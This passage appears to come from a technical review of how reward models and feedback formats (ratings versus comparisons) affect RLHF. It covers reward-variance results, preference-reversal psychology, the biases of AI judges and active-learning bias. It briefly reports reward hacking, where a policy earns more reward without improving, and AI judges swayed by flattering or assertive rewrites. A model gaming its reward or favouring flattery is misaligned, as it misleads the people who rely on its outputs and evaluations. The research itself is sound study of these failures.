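Labels can also mislead, even when people give them consistently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this with an example in which labelers judge a situation by what it leads to. An agent starts in a waiting state worth 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of taking it to a state worth −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to a state worth a large amount, after which it returns to the start.

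Suppose the large reward is 10 and the probability of leaving is 10%. The best policy keeps moving and earns 0.75 per step on average. A reward model that fits the labelers' judgments perfectly will rate the costly state 7.5 higher than the waiting state, because the costly state is one step from the large reward. An agent trained on that reward model stays in the costly state forever and earns −1 per step. The reward model would agree perfectly with new labels from the same labelers, so a held-out test would not reveal the problem.

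### From the reward model to the policy

Suppose instead that the labels express people's values exactly. High accuracy still doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training changes which answers the policy writes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that what matters is the value of the policy a reward model produces, and not just its prediction error on the original data. In the paper's analysis, the trained policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

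$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\tau$ is a temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the policy more strongly on answers with a high learned reward.

Suppose 99% of a policy's answers have a true reward of about 1, and the reward model scores and ranks them correctly. The remaining 1% have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them 4. A random pair contains one answer of each kind about 2% of the time, so the reward model is about 98% accurate. With $\tau = 0.5$, the bad answers make up 80% of the trained policy's answers, and average true reward falls from 0.98 to −0.6.

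Real training may stop before it gets that far. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward. It proves, in a simplified setting, that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable answers barely change the policy within a given training time. These wrong rewards become more dangerous if training runs longer or if the policy already gives the answers fairly often.

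The size of the differences between rewards matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely rewards differ among the answers a policy is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives the four egg answers 1, 0.99, 0.98 and −1. The order is right, so its accuracy is perfect. But if the policy almost never writes the fourth answer, its usual answers get nearly the same reward, and training barely favors one over another.

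Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

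Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answers, some written by the policy and some from a public dataset. As the share of public answers rose from none to all, accuracy on other public answers rose from 63% to 76%, but accuracy on the policy's own answers fell from 66% to 59%, and reward variance halved. A controller that chose the mix by accuracy on public answers would have used only public answers. They found that reward models that were accurate on public answers but less so on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward without getting better.

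Razin and colleagues also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave good and bad answers nearly the same score. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on public answers. The negative correlation shouldn't be generalized, because the data include this model, which was built to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more over longer training, when an inaccurate reward model can start to lower the true reward.

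How much accuracy matters also depends on how developers use the reward model. If they only use it to pick the best of several finished answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

Some reward model errors can even help training. Shang and colleagues show that, in their simplest setting, training raises an answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 with probability 30%, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%, and otherwise answers worth −1. The mediocre answer's score then rises about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy may get stuck on it. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy to the excellent one sooner, even though that reward would count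 as an error on a held-out test.

Shang and colleagues then trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since such answers receive little probability. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but the correlation still didn't reach 0.4.

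The finding about variance is the most directly relevant to a format controller. Ratings or graded comparisons might teach the reward model useful distances between answers, but a controller scored on pairwise accuracy would ignore this benefit. None of these studies compared formats in this way, so this point is inferred from how the accuracy test works.

### Does any learner need a measurable target?

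Every learner needs some measurable target, and developers who choose a feedback format by hand usually rely on a benchmark too. But a controller selects for its target repeatedly, so it has more opportunities to exploit the gap between the target and what people want. The size of that gap is therefore the practical issue, and it is much smaller for some targets than for others.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and checked which benchmark had predicted the results. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in policy performance, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark, designed around individual users' preferences, tracks the quality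 of the resulting policies much more closely than other benchmarks. Held-out accuracy can therefore be a useful target if the test resembles the intended use.

A controller can also seek confidence about something more useful than the exact reward function. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many reward functions lead to the same behavior, so a learner can waste questions telling them apart. Their method lets the designer choose what the learner should get right, such as the ranking of behaviors in the setting where a robot will work. In tests that included simulated robots and a language task, it beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

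The controller compares candidate reward functions from the learner's own belief with each other and favors questions that should bring them into agreement. It can't compare them with the true reward function, because the learner doesn't know it. This approach works if the belief is centered on a reward function close to the true one. If the response model is wrong, the candidates can all agree on the wrong behavior.

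A developer could instead measure the trained policy directly. This would account for variance and for the answers that training makes more common, but it would require training a policy for every payoff. Someone would also still have to judge that policy's answers. Bansal and colleagues' evaluators did this both by comparing answers and by rating them, and only the comparisons gave a clear winner.

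## What labelers intend, and whether the format changes their answers

A developer can't say which feedback format is more faithful to the labelers until someone defines labeler intent. The term can mean at least three things, and a format controller can fail differently under each.

### Three meanings of intent

The simplest meaning of intent is a stable ranking. The labeler already values each answer at some fixed amount, and every format measures those values with some error. The reward model is faithful if it ranks answers in the labeler's order. That order doesn't depend on the format, so the controller can miss it, and will do so if it favors a format whose errors are biased. The simulations described earlier all assume this kind of intent.

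Intent can also mean the judgment a person would reach after checking the facts and considering the answers in more than one way. A quick comparison and a quick rating may both differ from that judgment. If the person would reach the same judgment whichever question came first, there is still a fact about what they intend, which the reward model can get wrong. But a held-out set of quick answers doesn't measure that judgment, so a controller could raise its score on that set while the reward model moved further from what the person intends.

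On a third view, the question partly forms the preference. A labeler may care about accuracy, brevity and kindness without having settled how to trade them off, and the question then influences how they weigh them. A controller that chooses the format therefore partly determines the preference. If comparisons favor one answer and ratings favor the other, there may be no further fact about which one the labeler really prefers. Fidelity then has to be defined relative to a particular question, ideally one that resembles how people will use the system.

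In the earlier formula $R^* + d_i$, $d_i$ is the shift in what a person values when asked in format $i$. If the person's ranking is stable, $d_i$ is an error that a better method could remove, but if the question forms the preference, there is no $R^*$ left once the shifts are removed.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of psychology experiments and concludes that people often construct preferences when asked for them. The claim covers important, complex or unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments. It needn't apply to every pair of answers, since almost anyone would reject advice to boil an egg for forty minutes, whatever the feedback format.

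### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave students pairs of gambles with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

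In the first experiment, 173 students chose which gamble they would rather play from each of six pairs. About an hour later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. No money changed hands. The table gives the share of all responses that fell into each combination:

| Gamble chosen | Higher price for the safer gamble | Higher price for the riskier gamble |
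|---|---|---|
| Safer | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Riskier | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer gamble, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. They priced the safer gamble higher in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer gamble with probability $p$, and misreports their preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The four percentages in the table then determine $p(1-p)$. That product can't exceed 0.25, but the data gave 0.295, so random error can't fully explain the pattern. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the ones they didn't.

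Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a gamble by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. A choice between two gambles has no such starting point. One student said that the value of a gamble changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions. When they chose the safer gamble, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. The experimenters then interviewed 11 of them and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenters showed them how someone could use their answers to take their points without playing a gamble. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

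In the interviews, nine of the 11 students were willing to revise, which gives some support to the idea of a judgment on reflection. But the experimenters were pushing for consistency, so the students may have made up a consistent preference instead of discovering one. The same doubt applies to two later studies that Slovic describes, in which reversals disappeared from experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

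These experiments compare choices with prices, and language-model labelers don't usually name prices. Slovic notes that when people rated how attractive a gamble was, they relied mainly on the probabilities, just as they did when choosing. So the experiments show that the form of a question can reverse people's preferences, but not that ratings and comparisons will conflict.

### Weights that change with the question

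*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) proposed a more general explanation, that an option's most important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In a problem about highway safety, one of two programs saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives.

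A simple version of the idea gives an answer two qualities, accuracy $a$ and readability $b$, and lets the weight depend on the format $f$:

$$V_f = w_f\,a + (1-w_f)\,b.$$

Suppose one response scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for readability, and another scores 6 and 7. If labelers put a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on readability when they compare responses, the more accurate response wins by 6.8 to 6.3. If they weight the two equally when they rate responses, the more readable one wins by 6.5 to 6.0. The order flips at an accuracy weight of 0.6. If the second response scored only 1 for accuracy, it would lose in both cases.

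Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the weight people gave the most important attribute in ratings fell between its weight in choices and its weight in matching. This suggests that comparisons and ratings do differ, though by less than the gap between 67% and 4%.

### One option at a time

Labelers usually see one answer at a time when they rate, and see answers side by side when they compare. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) separated this difference from the difference in response scale. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY and stated the salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one.

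Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries:

| Candidate | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Everyone answered in dollars, so the reversal must have come from how the candidates were presented. Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. The students knew what a good grade average was, but could hardly tell whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot until they saw the other candidate.

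An experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee and colleagues review, comes even closer to the formats that reward models use. People judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each side $500. In direct comparisons, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when people rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one more acceptable.

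The same could happen with the egg answers. A labeler who sees only answer B, which gives the time for a hard egg, may not notice that it leaves out soft eggs. The omission is obvious next to answer A. A spelling mistake would be easy to spot either way. If this carries over, labelers should give more weight to completeness when they compare answers and more weight to visible flaws when they rate them one at a time. The effect should be weaker among labelers who rate many answers in a row, because they can remember earlier ones.

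Labelers can judge answers one at a time or side by side, and neither is automatically right. Comparing answers can expose a serious omission, but a chatbot user usually reads one reply, so a small difference that shows up only side by side may not matter to them.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons agree on language-model output. Alpaca-7B wrote five responses to each of 5,200 instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs. People also judged 500 of these pairs. The researchers told all the labelers to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, as well as their own opinion. They turned the ratings into comparisons by treating the response with the higher rating as the winner.

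The formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, but its results tables give them this way round.) Most of these disagreements are not reversals. Adding up the cells of the tables gives this breakdown:

| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
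| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave opposite winners for about one in seven of the pairs that people judged. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed for 34% of those judged by people and 38% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Ties account for most of the rest, and the procedure produced some of them. The instructions on the comparison form were to use the "equal" button sparingly, but people could freely give two responses the same rating. When GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its choice after the responses swapped places, the researchers recorded a tie, although the model may have favored one position. Equal ratings can also hide a real preference, as they did in almost half of such pairs in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference data.

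But the formats still don't agree well when ties are removed from the count. If the verdicts in the two formats were unrelated, and each verdict kept its overall frequency, they would match on 33% of the human pairs and 38% of the AI pairs. The actual figures are only 8 and 4 points higher.

To find out why the formats differed, Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their answers on 50 instructions. They conclude in their abstract that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. The opposite happened in one of the paper's examples. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and neither response succeeded. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the denser one, and one of those two called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the responses checked them against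 the rules and gave the denser one a 2 and the other a 4.

The explanations make it plausible that labelers look for different things in different formats, but they don't show that the formats differ in a consistent direction. In the main data, longer responses didn't get higher ratings, and the responses that won comparisons weren't longer than those that lost.

### How much of the gap is noise

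One could reply to these results that the responses were nearly equal in quality, so labelers were close to guessing in both formats. The study's figure for human agreement seems to support this. When a fourth person compared the same responses as three others, they agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time.

That figure isn't directly comparable to the 40.6% agreement between formats, because it gives half credit when only one side calls a tie. Scoring the two formats the same way raises their agreement to 63.1%. By this measure, changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. But the format comparison used the combined judgments of three people on each side, which should be steadier than one person's. If both formats measured the same ranking equally well, they should agree more often than a single labeler agrees with a group.

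Noise could still produce the observed number of reversals. Suppose the combined verdict in each format favors the better response 78% of the time, and the errors are independent. The two formats would then produce opposite winners in $2 \times 0.78 \times 0.22$, or 34%, of the pairs where both produce a winner, which is the rate observed among people.

The reversed pairs were also closer in quality, with human ratings that differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats agreed on a winner. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when responses are this close, people fall back on whichever aspect of quality matters most to them. But the smaller gap is consistent with both that explanation and simple noise. In the weighting example above, a moderate change in weights reversed a close pair but not a lopsided one, and random error would tend to do the same.

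Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out noise because the reversals they found ran overwhelmingly in one direction. An equivalent test here would be to check whether the responses that win comparisons but lose on ratings share some quality, such as accuracy. Bansal and colleagues don't report such a test. They also had 13 people give ratings and a different 13 make comparisons, so their human data can't show that any one person's answers changed with the format.

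Their reward models offer a better test. If ratings and comparisons were noisy measurements of a single ranking, the reward model that learned that ranking better should score higher under either kind of evaluation. Noisy evaluation could shrink its lead but shouldn't reverse it. Among human evaluators, the comparison-trained model led clearly under comparisons but nearly tied under ratings, so noise could still explain the difference.

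When GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, the lead did reverse with the evaluation format. In a version with smaller reward models, the comparison-trained model was 3.4 points ahead when the judge compared responses and 5.7 points behind when it rated them. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so that both reward models used the same loss. The comparison-trained model was still 2.3 points ahead under comparisons and 4 points behind under ratings. The gaps are modest, but the lead reversed in every variation the study tried. The two formats probably do reward different things for this AI labeler, but whether they do for the human labelers remains open.

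In another experiment, labelers saw both responses together and rated each one. When converted to comparisons, these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This resembles Hsee's design, because the scale stays the same and only the presentation changes. But the study doesn't report how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree, so it's hard to tell how much of the 58% is due to seeing the responses together.

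### People who answer the same question twice

Labelers can be inconsistent even within a single format. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM dataset for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

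The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical each time. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers based these classifications on their own reading of the content, and they chose the sample because the ratings conflicted.

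Non-attitudes don't fit any of the three meanings of intent. If a labeler has no view about a greeting, a controller has no intent to match, but any format that requires an answer will still produce a label.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that labelers' inconsistency leans toward permissiveness, so it won't average out like noise. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a reasonable warning about combining labels, but the pattern may have another explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency could go together without inconsistency causing leniency.

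Consistent labelers can also mislead a developer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal their different interpretations.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measures the noise in both formats on the same material, though with images instead of text. Five people judged the aesthetics of 612 pairs, and the study converted their ratings into comparisons. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. Ratings were therefore somewhat noisier, which suggests that noise also explains part of the gap in Bansal and colleagues' data. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that comparisons are more faithful, because seeing two images side by side may draw all five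 people to the same striking feature.

### AI judges

The evidence on AI judges is more detailed because developers can ask them the same question repeatedly at little cost, but it applies to people only by analogy. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open language models as judges of existing chatbot responses. They took the response a judge had ranked lower, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when it compared responses, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately.

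In another test, the correct answer was known to be a tie. The judges were told to consider only whether responses followed a set of formatting rules, and a program had confirmed that both responses followed all of them. When scoring the responses, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing them, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed it, and tended to favor the responses with the added style. Since the instructions specified what the judges should value, this effect of the feedback format was plainly an error.

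Separate scoring looks much safer in these results, but part of its advantage may come from judges giving most responses the same score. Such judges are hard to distract, but they may also overlook real differences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the same models picked winners in comparisons, and often picked a different one when asked again. A reward model trained on a single round of those comparisons would receive a definite preference for every pair, even where the judge had no preference.

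## When faster learning costs fidelity

A quick feedback format reduces fidelity when it has a systematic error that doesn't show up in the progress signal. Random error shrinks as labels accumulate, but systematic error stays the same size, so the best format for a small project can be the wrong one for a large project.

### A bias the controller can't measure

Suppose a reward model has to learn how much better answer A is than answer B. Comparisons give an unbiased estimate of this gap, with an average squared error of $4/n$ after $n$ labels. Ratings are less noisy, but labelers who see B on its own overlook what it leaves out, which makes the estimated gap 0.3 points too small. The average squared errors are

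$$E_{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{4}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{ratings}} = 0.3^2 + \frac{1}{n} = 0.09 + \frac{1}{n}.$$

They are equal at $n = 3/0.09 \approx 33.3$, so ratings are better up to 33 labels and worse from 34 on.

Suppose the controller tests reward models on held-out ratings. These ratings have the same 0.3-point shift, so a model trained on ratings appears to have no bias, while a model trained on comparisons appears to be off by 0.3. The table leaves out the noise in the held-out ratings, which adds the same amount to both measurements.

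| Labels | True error, comparisons | True error, ratings | Measured error, comparisons | Measured error, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.490 | 0.100 |
| 33 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.211 | 0.030 |
| 34 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.208 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.001 |

At 10 labels, the controller correctly chooses ratings. At 1,000 labels, it measures the ratings-trained model's error as 94 times smaller than the other model's, but the actual error is about 23 times larger. No change in the measurements shows the developer when the ratings-trained model becomes the less accurate one.

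Switching from ratings to comparisons later doesn't fully correct the error. If the learner collects 33 ratings and then 100 comparisons, and gives more weight to the less noisy ratings, its squared error is 0.046, compared with 0.040 if it uses the 100 comparisons alone.

The crossover exists only because of the bias. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that when answers are noisy but unbiased, adding labels reduces the errors of comparisons and numeric scores at the same rate, apart from constant factors. The better format then depends on how noisy each label is, not on how many labels the project collects.

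### When the trade is worth making

A biased format is a good choice when the budget is small enough. With the noise levels in this example, a format with bias $b$ is better below $3/b^2$ labels, which is 300 labels for a bias of 0.1 and more than 3,000 for a bias of 0.03. Ratings may also be cheaper to collect, but collecting more of them doesn't remove their bias. Even if ratings were free, 45 comparisons would be more accurate than any number of them, because $4/45$ is less than the squared bias of 0.09.

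How the bias affects the final policy also matters. A 0.3-point error in B's favor leaves the order unchanged if answer A is really better by 1 point, but puts answer B ahead if A is better by only 0.2 points. A shift that raises every answer's reward equally does no harm, because policy training depends on differences between rewards.

If ratings favor polished answers throughout a dataset, they all share the same error, so the relevant $n$ for the crossover is the size of the whole dataset, not the number of labels per pair of answers. Language-model projects may collect only one or two labels per pair, but with tens of thousands of labels in total, even a small bias of this kind can outweigh the noise. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't a measured result.

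The calculation also assumes a true gap between A and B, which may not exist if the question partly forms the preference.

### Overestimating the labeler's reliability

A wrong rationality coefficient can also make quick learning misleading. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the source of the baseline method in the tests of adaptive feedback selection, explains the danger with three propositions:

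- If a person always picks the best option, the true reward function is among those that best explain the answers, whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes.
- A higher assumed $\beta$ makes the learner more confident.
- If a person picks a worse option, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

The proof of the second proposition only compares the extremes, where $\beta$ is zero or very large. Between them, confidence doesn't always rise with $\beta$. Suppose two candidate reward functions both favor the option the person chose, one by 1 point and the other by 3. With $\beta = 1$, the learner assigns the second candidate a higher probability, but with a very large $\beta$, it assigns them equal probabilities again.

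The third proposition explains why overestimating reliability does more damage than underestimating it. If someone picks an option that is worse by 1 point, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function is 27% with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7% with $\beta = 5$. With INQUIRE's value of 20, it is about two in a billion, so a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward function.

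Ghosal and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid with four tile colors, where the learner had to work out each color's point value. It received five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops from a simulated person. When the person was unreliable, a learner that estimated $\beta$ did much better than one that assumed $\beta = 1$, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Assuming too low a value did little harm to the learned behavior but made the estimated rewards less accurate. They advise developers who can't estimate $\beta$ well to err on the low side.

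That advice is less safe for a format controller, which uses $\beta$ both to choose a question and to interpret the answer. The researchers separated these roles by giving the learner correct values for one role and default values for the other. In one test, the simulated person was very reliable at comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and very unreliable at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$), while the default was 1 for every format. The values used to choose questions mattered most. The default was too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations, so the learner undervalued comparisons.

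In another test, the default $\beta$ was 10, far too high for every format, and demonstrations were the most reliable format. Even with the wrong values, the learner mostly requested demonstrations, but it treated them as more reliable than they were. The values used to interpret the answers therefore mattered more than the values used to choose the format. A cautious $\beta$ is a good safeguard when interpreting answers, but it can lead the controller to neglect a reliable format.

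The most informative format depends on the person's reliability, $\beta$, even when $\beta$ is the same for every format. In a small worked example in the paper, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons once $\beta$ rose above about 1. This weakens the case for always starting with demonstrations, which can waste questions on someone who finds demonstrating difficult.

### What calibration can and can't repair

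Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ in a calibration stage. They gave a person a known reward function, such as a number of points for each tile color, and asked for feedback that followed it. They then found the $\beta$ that made the person's answers most probable. In simulation, the estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average. However, the learner used 20 calibration answers in each format to help interpret five real ones, so calibration makes more sense for labelers who will stay for a long project.

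The method treats every departure from the known reward as noise, but people can also err in a consistent direction. The simulated biases were caring too little about later rewards, focusing on the most intense moment, and overestimating the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. When a simulated person was both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, the average regret, meaning the share of achievable reward that the robot missed, fell from 0.37 with the default $\beta$ to 0.11 with a fitted one. It was 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases.

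Optimism was harder to correct for, for two reasons. The best-fitting $\beta$ varied from one reward function to another, so a value from calibration didn't transfer well. Under strong optimism, all the candidate reward functions also explained the person's behavior about equally badly.

Extreme short-sightedness caused a different failure. The response model fitted the answers well, and $\beta$ barely changed between reward functions, but many reward functions fitted equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the correct one. A controller that measured progress by how well the response model predicted the person's answers would not have detected this failure.

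Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the piece keep sliding if the player did nothing. They estimated $\beta$ from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

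Fitting $\beta$ instead of assuming $\beta = 1$ significantly improved learning from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) and, most clearly, learning in which the program chose between the two formats ($p = 0.0001$). It made no significant difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, and each person's five trials aren't independent, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

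Because the participants followed a given reward function, the study measured only how reliably they carried out instructions in each format. A language-model developer could run a similar calibration by asking labelers to judge answers using a fixed rule, such as "prefer the factually correct one". The labelers might be more or less reliable when they have to balance accuracy against kindness.

### When informative questions make a wrong model worse

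If the learner's model is wrong, the choice of questions can add to the error. Suppose labelers prefer medium-length answers, so that an answer's value is $1 - x^2$, where $x$ runs from −1 for a very short answer to 1 for a very long one. The learner wrongly assumes that value is linear in $x$. Answers at the two ends are the most informative for fitting a line, so the controller asks only about very short and very long answers. Both have a value of 0, so the learner concludes that answers of every length have a value of 0.

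A learner that asked about random lengths would predict the average value, $2/3$, for every length. This prediction is also wrong, but its mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.53 for the learner that asked the more informative questions. More labels at the two ends would make that learner more certain without reducing its error.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this effect in simulations. In one set of 1,000 experiments, the truth was a curve with one bend and the learner asked 100 questions, chosen either by information gain or at random. When the learner's model could represent the curve, information gain led to faster learning, and both methods ended up equally accurate. When the model could represent only straight lines, information gain led to worse predictions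 than random questions. The excess error grew as the model got further from the truth.

They found the same pattern in a preference-learning task, where simulated people chose between a gamble and no change in their money. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model that describes such choices better than classical decision theory. The learner assumed classical decision theory, and it predicted choices across all 200 gambles less accurately when it picked the most informative questions than when it picked questions randomly. This task is closer to reward learning than curve fitting is, because the error lies in the assumed link between what people value and what they choose.

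Assuming noisier answers reduced the problem. In the curve-fitting experiments, multiplying the assumed standard deviation by ten removed the disadvantage of information gain. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the questions the learner had chosen under the old assumption. The improvement was almost as large, so it came mainly from less confident predictions rather than better questions. However, a learner that assumes noisier answers can conclude less from the same number of labels.

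*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes how the learner updates its belief. Its method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

### Three parts of the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break down the error of a learner whose model is wrong. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best prediction that the model can make, and $\hat f$ the prediction it has learned so far. Averaged over the questions on which the developer will test the learner, the squared error is

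$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation bias}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]}_{\text{amplification or de-amplification}}.$$

Misspecification bias is the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters, so no choice of questions can reduce it. Estimation bias comes from learning the wrong parameters. In the answer-length example, misspecification bias is 0.09, estimation bias is 0.44, and the last term is zero.

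The last term is positive when the errors add up and negative when they partly cancel. Suppose the true value of an answer is 1, and the best prediction the model can make is 0.7. If the learner predicts 0.5, both errors are in the same direction, and the squared error is $0.09 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.25$. If it predicts 0.9, it is equally far from 0.7, but the squared error is $0.09 + 0.04 - 0.12 = 0.01$.

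Information gain ignores both the last term and the difference between the training and test questions. The paper's selection rule, R-IDeA, includes all three considerations:

$$\text{score}(x) = IG(x)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D(h \cup \{x\})}{D(h)}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(x) - g(x)| - \tau}{\kappa}\right).$$

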